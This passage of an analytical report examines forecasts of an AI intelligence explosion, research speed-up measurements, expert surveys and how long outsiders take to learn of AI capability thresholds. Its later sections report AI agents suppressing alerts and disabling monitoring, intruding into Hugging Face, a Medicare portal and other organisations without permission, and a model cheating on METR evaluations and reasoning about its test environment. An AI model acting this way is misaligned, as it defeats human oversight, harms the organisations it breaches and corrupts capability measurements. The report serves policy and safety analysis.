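Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly work at the company has changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code on laptops like those at any other technology company. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 AI agents were writing and editing whole files. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. have collected most of the published measurements of how these tools affect research. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of AI spending from an OpenAI report.

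| Measured by | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Effect of AI on experienced open-source developers | Lower productivity |
| METR, May 2026 | Technical workers' estimates of their own speed-up | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Its staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 4 times |
| Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | Code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8 times |
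| Anthropic, five months to August 2026 | Share of research and development that AI completes under only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26% |
| OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | Share of research computing used to run coding AI | Up 100 times |
| OpenAI, February to August 2026 | Median researcher's daily spending on AI | From almost nothing to about $600 |

The trend is clearly upward, but it is hard to tell from these numbers how large the speed-up is. A person who reports working four times as fast has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a small tool, and finishing those quickly feels like a large gain even if it adds little to the research. Anthropic's staff also have the difficulty of judging their own employer's product. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure of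 4 is very likely too high.

That fourfold gain is also well short of the uplift of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder, because their figure is for research as a whole, including the wait for experiments. A fourfold gain in the work that people do at their desks would speed up research as a whole by much less than four times.

The amount of code is an even weaker guide. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as AI wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. More code can also mean that the same work takes more lines. OpenAI's spending figures show how much its researchers use AI, and presumably they find it worth the money, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output. Willison noticed that spending climbed steeply from late July and guessed that OpenAI's staff had just gained access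 to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's index of how much research AI leads comes closest to the measure needed to check the forecasts. The index rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is very fast, but the effect on research speed so far may be modest. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The index also depends on judgements about which work AI led. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it used its own models to make these judgements.

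OpenAI made a similar claim in September, reporting that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of its paper by Chan and colleagues. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

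AI's results are more uneven on tests of particular skills. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the companies' own reports, in which AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fails at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Anthropic also compared AI's decisions about research with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models. This is a small advantage in research taste, the skill on which Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast relies most.

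Outside measurements would help with the problem of self-report, but Anthropic's redactions limit what other researchers can learn from METR's November report.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A speed-up in research makes progress accelerate by itself only if each improvement in AI leads to a large enough further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI's abilities grow faster and faster with no growth in the number of people or the supply of chips. They express the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

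loop strength = return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms.

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if their product is above 1.

The paper estimates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so the return is 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In past models, that score rises with training compute at a rate that makes the third number about 6.5. The paper assumes that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute does. The middle number must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the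 index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from one to the other made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that, and the authors have to use a rougher comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show any speed-up from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the staff's fourfold speed-up developed over those 16 points, the gain was

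4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or about 9% a point. By this estimate the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the speed-up would have had to be about twelvefold.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Besides the tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year, which comes from a study published in 2024, the authors list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts the improvement at tenfold a year when all parts of AI development count. That would roughly double the return to research. The table shows the strength of the loop for both rates and for the range of self-reported speed-ups, with everything else as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation:

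| Speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength, algorithms improving 3 times a year | Loop strength, algorithms improving 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the bottom right-hand value is above 1, and it requires both the highest speed-up and the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress. With the speed-ups that METR's survey found, the loop would have to be about two to seven times as strong to reach 1. Research inputs have probably been growing faster too, because OpenAI's use of coding AI has surged, which would lower the return to research further. All these figures are calculated as if a speed-up in people's work were a speed-up in research, which makes the loop look stronger than it is.

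An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the speed-up grew from nothing to 1.5 times over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 times over the last six. The average would still be 9% a point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

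In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, who helped write the paper, describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues reach a more urgent conclusion. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They report that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. If AI then did all the research, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the range researchers have estimated for three areas of AI, and if no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten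 times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

The paper usefully shows what people inside and outside the companies consider possible, but it adds little independent evidence on the strength of the loop. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for the claim about the threshold, and Davidson and Eth, whose earlier work provides much of its reasoning, co-wrote it. The paper also describes AI progress in the last few years as rapid but largely steady, whereas a strong loop should already have made progress accelerate. Steady progress is compatible with a weaker loop, because AI's help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

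### Why full automation could be different

Measurements of current AI research come from a period when people still do much of the work. The part left to people limits the overall speed, so a small advance near full automation, such as going from 98% to 99%, can matter as much as automating the first half.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. Each chip can do more of the research that AI can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Because the tasks are complements, adding AI labour to the automated ones brings less and less benefit unless the human share keeps shrinking. A company could gain little from running twice as many AI agents, but much more from an AI model that could take over one more kind of task. The paper's model deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments.

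Once AI can do every research task, the research workforce grows as the software becomes more efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

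In the table of elasticities above, a hundredfold increase in labour on fixed chips produces a gain of anywhere from nothing to 35 times. The compute bottleneck matters most when labour has grown this much and the supply of chips has not. While researchers are scarce, a shortage of compute for experiments may hardly show in the data, so a measurement taken now could make the loop after full automation look stronger than it will be.

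Today's gains may also come from the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit, so gains come quickly at first and then diminish. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the code that runs calculations on a chip achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, research can at most double it. If a training process has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling until AI can improve the other part, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

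A company could therefore see its AI improve very quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as writing faster code or proving theorems, while its other abilities improve at the old pace. Software research might accelerate for months without bringing AI much closer to superintelligence. The other abilities might also catch up suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data, and that this could quickly improve everything else.

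Today's measurements also don't capture another limit, the time each round of AI improving AI takes. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord considers the length of each round a neglected influence on the result. Training runs appear to be the main delay, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far companies could shorten them or work around them by repeatedly improving the same model.

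### Measurements that would change the estimate

AI companies could answer several of these questions from their own records or with cheap experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There is almost no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research.

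| Measurement | Would shorten the estimated window | Would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Research gain from each new model | Well above 15% per index point, several times in a row | Near 9% or lower |
| Small experiments | They predict full-scale results better as AI improves | Useful experiments have to grow with the largest models |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows faster than research inputs | Grows no faster although AI labour surges |
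| Advances made by AI | Include new kinds of algorithm and ways to learn from less data | Remain mostly optimisations that are easy to check |
| Time between generations of AI | Falls as research speeds up | Stays at several months |

The most convincing test of the compute bottleneck would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human staff, but companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a lot from both together, that would imply that labour and compute are complements and σ is low.

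The research gain from each new model mostly affects when AI will take over the research, and so when the window opens. Once AI has reached human level, researchers are no longer scarce, and the length of the window depends much more on whether they can make progress without more chips. Published data on speed-ups have improved a great deal since 2025, but the best public estimate of σ still rests on 27 observations that support opposite answers.

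## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms say

The models depend heavily on their authors' judgement, because nobody has measured some of their most important inputs well. Surveys draw on the judgement of hundreds of people instead. Most surveys about advanced AI cover only when human-level AI will arrive. A few also cover how soon superintelligence would follow, and AI researchers tend to expect a much longer interval than the models predict.

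### What AI researchers expect

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), they defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

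The groups disagreed. According to the results page of PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, 170 people replied. Among those on a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median probability of a transition within two years was 5%, and within thirty years it was 50%. The medians for people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence were 15% and 90%. The other two groups gave 55% and 60% for thirty years, so the conference attendees raised the overall figure of 75% considerably. The mean answer for two years was 19%, almost twice the median, because a minority thought a fast transition quite likely. Someone who wanted to weight every respondent's opinion equally would use the mean.

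The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. Its HLMI is harder to reach than Müller and Bostrom's, since unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of three questions about what happens next. Each respondent received one of them, chosen at random:

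- How likely is it that, within two years of HLMI and within thirty, there will be AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", in the sense of either much greater ability or much lower cost?
- How likely is it that the pace of global technological improvement will increase dramatically, for example tenfold, within the same two periods?
- How likely is it that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct? In the version respondents read, AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast.

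*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2016, 2022 and 2023 survey rounds all included these questions. In 2023, about 280 respondents gave a median 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years and 60% within thirty. The median chances of the technological speed-up over the same periods were 20% and 80%. Of the 299 people who judged the intelligence explosion argument, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely.

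These opinions have hardly moved. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, also reports that 29% of respondents called the explosion argument likely or quite likely. Only one of the four median probabilities changed between 2016 and 2023. The chance of vastly better AI within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%. In the same period, the median date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047. Perhaps researchers learned a lot about how fast AI was approaching human level but nothing about what would follow. They may also have given quick, round answers to a question they had not thought about much.

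AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives a sample of 1,580 and a median date of 2042 for HLMI. The article gives no results for the three questions about what happens after human-level AI arrives. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has used almost identical questions every time, so the fourth round probably included these three.

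### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), users forecast the time from the first "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026, the median across 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of less than 8.5 months and a 25% chance of more than 117 months (nearly ten years). Interpolating between these figures gives about a 47% chance of two years or less.

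Neither end of this interval matches the window between human-level AI and superintelligence. Weak AGI is a single system that passes a few set tests, including a school mathematics exam and an Atari video game, so it could arrive well before AI can do the work of human professionals. The AI at the other end must match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, or learn to do so within seven days. It is also allowed to design other machines to do the task. The tasks include cooking, psychotherapy, Nobel-quality science and professional sport, which calls for excellent robots. But this AI only has to equal the best humans, not far exceed them as a superintelligence would.

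The median forecast on the question by the user casens fell from 42.2 months in late 2024 to 29.9 months by July 2025. Two readings taken four days apart in October 2025 were 28.7 and 32.6 months, so a change of a few months means little. In July 2025, forecasters still gave a 12% chance that the interval would exceed fifty years.

The forecast interval is shorter when the end point is less demanding. Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* asks about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that has to answer questions but not do physical tasks such as cooking or playing football. In late 2024 the median forecast for the oracle was 19.7 months, less than half the median for superintelligent AI at the time. By October 2025 it had risen to about 22 months, and the gap between the two medians had narrowed.

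The site's forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median date is September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI, which has to meet a stricter standard. Those dates are 38 months apart, yet the forecast for superintelligence is only 28 months after weak AGI. The difference between two medians is a rough guide at best, but the mismatch is probably partly due to who answered. About 1,900 people forecast the date of general AI, more than five times as many as forecast the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence. Those who chose to answer the interval question may expect faster progress than the rest.

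### Surveys that leave out the interval

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, which it described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the panel's median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In late spring 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Neither question concerns how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI.

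The panel also answered a question about the speed of AI progress, but only up to 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute first presented this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected its report. The figure is a forecast of panellists' answers, so it isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress, and it can't be used to estimate the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

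The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and also asked about AGI and superintelligence separately. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and 6% thought superintelligence did. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over half thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and about 70% thought superintelligence does. The sample is small, but the answers raise the possibility, which surveys of the interval leave out, that superintelligence needs a discovery human-level AI does not. The length of the interval would then depend on how long AI takes to make that discovery.

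The table shows the results that bear on the interval, along with the arrival date from the fourth AI Impacts survey for comparison.

| Source | Start point | End point | Chance within 2 years | Longer-term result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% within 30 years |
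| Müller and Bostrom, most cited researchers | Same | Same | 5% | 50% within 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 10% | 50% within 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Same | Same | 10% | 60% within 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Same | Technological progress dramatically faster, e.g. tenfold | 20% | 80% within 30 years |
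| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI | AI equals the best humans at any task | About 47% | Median 28 months |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | About 51% | Median 22 months |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | None: arrival only | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not reported | Median date 2042 |

### How wording changes the answers

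The best-known framing effect in these surveys is the gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would surpass people at every task, and others when machines would surpass people at every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time. The gap was still 56 years in the fourth round.

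Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations question led to later estimates. Before answering it, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and tried to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although the question was about what would be feasible.

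The same problem could affect the questions about the interval. They define HLMI by tasks but require the superintelligence that follows to be vastly better at all *professions*. Respondents who think professions are much harder to automate than tasks might add decades to the interval for that reason, whatever they believe about AI improving itself. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the chance of HLMI by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Others gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers put the 50% point at 17 years. The questions about the interval between HLMI and superintelligence used only fixed periods, the format that produced later dates for HLMI. A smooth curve through 10% at two years and 60% at thirty reaches 50% after about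 twenty years. If the other format had the same effect here, the median would be closer to ten.

Some of the survey's wording should instead have shortened the interval. To count as HLMI, AI must do every task, including physical work such as wiring a house. AI could therefore match professionals at all cognitive work years before it qualified, and those years are part of the window but not of the survey's interval. By the time machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, they might already be far ahead in many fields. The end point is also easy to reach in one respect, because AI that was only "vastly cheaper" than people at all professions would count. The median respondent still gave only a 10% chance of reaching it within two years of HLMI.

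The published arrival dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The figures for the interval at least avoid this problem, because they are medians of the raw answers.

### Who answers

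About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, as did about 10% of those invited to the fourth. Grace argues that this is normal for a survey of its size, and that the invitation was too vague to attract mainly people worried about AI. Hardly anyone who started the survey dropped out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may still include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

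More seriously, publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone an expert on takeoff. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth round, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These staff see most directly how much AI speeds up research, although they also have a stake in the answer.

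Metaculus forecasters have more practice with probabilities, but they choose their own questions, and this one may not resolve until its scheduled date of 2200. Forecasters soon find out if they are wrong about next year's test scores, but they can't check their forecasts of the interval until it is over. Even superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, may have no special advantage here. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, finds limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical fields such as AI or to distant events.

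### Why researchers expect a longer window than the models

A curve fitted to the AI Impacts survey answers puts superintelligence about twenty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while the median forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson put it around a year or less after human-level AI. Wording could explain part of the difference, but the two groups also seem to disagree about the order in which AI will take over different kinds of work.

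In the 2023 survey, respondents named occupations they thought would be among the last that machines could fully take over, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. The survey's combined forecast was that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, by 2042, five years before the median date for HLMI. On this view, people would do most AI research until shortly before HLMI, so AI would have had little time to speed up its own development before the interval begins.

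In the models, by contrast, AI research is automated before most other work. Like Davidson and colleagues, Chan and colleagues think this may happen, partly because AI research has many clear measures of success. If so, AI will already be improving quickly by the time it can do every other job, and superintelligence could follow soon after. Newer evidence supports this assumption. Some researchers at leading companies now leave all their coding to AI, and Chan and colleagues think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. But a short window also depends on progress continuing to accelerate after that, which this evidence doesn't show.

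Respondents may also be allowing for obstacles that the models leave out, such as regulation, wars, electricity shortages and unforeseen problems. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The survey's end point also covers all professions, including those that need capable robots, while the models mostly cover only cognitive work.

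The case for trusting the surveys is that hundreds of people with technical knowledge are unlikely to share one modeller's mistake. The main takeoff models share some of their inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging many rough guesses can give quite an accurate estimate even when most of them are poor, because errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel out. But it doesn't correct a mistake most respondents share, such as misreading the question or never having considered what AI systems could contribute to AI research.

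Models are a better guide than surveys to the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, provided that readers take the models' wide ranges seriously. Modellers have to state their assumptions, so other people can find and correct errors, as happened with the AI 2027 forecasts. Nobody can examine the reasoning behind a researcher's survey answer of 10%. The surveys are still a reason to put more weight on the long end of the models' ranges than the modellers do.

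Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who disagree by decades about when AI will reach human level can make almost the same predictions for the following year, so accuracy on those predictions is little evidence of who is right about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

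## How long before outsiders know a threshold has been crossed

A government can act on human-level AI only after it finds out that a company has built it. The detection lag has four parts:

detection lag = noticing + testing + notification + confirmation.

Before outsiders know that a model has crossed a threshold, someone at the company has to notice a new ability, the company has to test how far it goes and tell an authority, and the authority has to check the claim. The company controls the first three steps, and may itself be slow to learn what the model can do. A model can have an ability for months before anyone tries the prompts and tools that bring it out. A company's monitoring can also fail. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported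 in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Why release dates understate the lag

Staff at an AI company use a new model before the public can. While they test it, add safeguards and decide whether to sell it, they can also use it for AI research, the use that matters most in forecasts of a short window. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, another in August or September, and the last in September or October. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says they are better than any model the public has seen. METR described them in a public report on 5 November, when the oldest had existed for three to four months.

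Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and releases it in June, and a government laboratory confirms in July that it has reached human level. The lag is one month counted from release, but the company has had the model for six months. If the model is most valuable for doing research, the company may never release it.

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident.

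### What a test can establish

Testers who have the model may still be unable to tell how capable it is. METR's time horizon, which several of the forecasts use, shows the difficulty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time.

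METR can measure a model's time horizon reliably only if the model fails often enough. Once the model completes nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate beyond the longest tasks from a handful of failures. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had already reached that limit with Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. To measure a horizon of a working month, METR would need much longer tasks and would have to find out how long skilled people take to complete them.

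OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, either by exploiting bugs in the tests or by using methods the tasks ruled out. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
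| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

A law might restrict any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. Sol would be below the limit by METR's standard method and above it by either of the others. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, they take eleven months to rise from 11.3 hours to 71, and eighteen months to rise from 11.3 to 270. A dispute over scoring could therefore shift the start of a restriction by more time than some forecasts allow between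 human-level AI and superintelligence.

A law of this kind would have to specify the tasks, the instructions and the treatment of cheating, since METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Under the standard method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so cheating could keep it under the legal limit. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and METR found that Sol reasoned about the test environment.

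### A capability threshold in dispute

A threshold can also depend on judgement instead of a fixed score. Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it is crossed only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause.

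In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, although Anthropic had cooperated and given it unusually deep access.

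Even then, the answer was only "plausible". The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

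Some of this delay would remain no matter who did the measuring. A high score from one new model could be luck, so evaluators need scores from several models before they can tell that progress has sped up. The change METR found dates from about October 2025, a year before the investigation ended. A threshold for what a single model can do would avoid the wait for more models, but it would run into the measurement problems that METR had with Sol.

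Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so an authority that wanted to confirm METR's finding would also have to repeat part of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. His argument is a reasonable one against publication, but not against showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

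### How long companies took to disclose incidents

Incidents are easier to date than capabilities. The table covers four cases from 2026 in which AI agents entered systems without permission, or a company had to account for similar behaviour.

| Incident | Happened | Company learned | Authorities told | Public by | Known lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | November | 12 weeks to the government |
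| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear | 21 July | 10 days to the public |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months to the public |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | About 19 September | About 4 months to the public |

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the date of the company's discovery in the Hugging Face case, and the Associated Press gives the date of OpenAI's announcement. The dates for Anthropic come from the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

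Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face case fastest, probably because the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were likely responsible. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn what had happened, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the Australian government. It learned of the case only after the Hugging Face attack, when it had good reason to look for others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "a wave of admissions" after that attack.

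These are only the incidents that became public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. No court has ruled on the complaint. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who calls the company's response since July "extensive and transparent" and objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If the state's figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents. The state served its subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, so an authority with legal powers could get a fuller count within months.

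The time companies take to disclose incidents is an imperfect guide to how long a capability would stay unknown. An attack leaves records, and someone outside the company often notices that something is wrong. When a model becomes as good at research as the company's best scientists, nobody outside is harmed or has a reason to raise the alarm. This suggests a longer lag for capabilities. But companies test for capabilities all the time and like to announce good results to customers and investors, whereas incidents embarrass them. Companies may also find incidents faster now that they know what to look for.

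The 113 days in the Anthropic case are closer to what a government would face, but they come from one company that had invited the evaluators in. A company that wanted to hide a capability could make the lag much longer.

### Reporting deadlines

Three laws require AI companies to report some of these things to an authority. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for large training runs and serious incidents.

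| Rule | What companies report | Deadline | Models used only internally | What officials would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Covered | An accident, or a model that deceives its developer |
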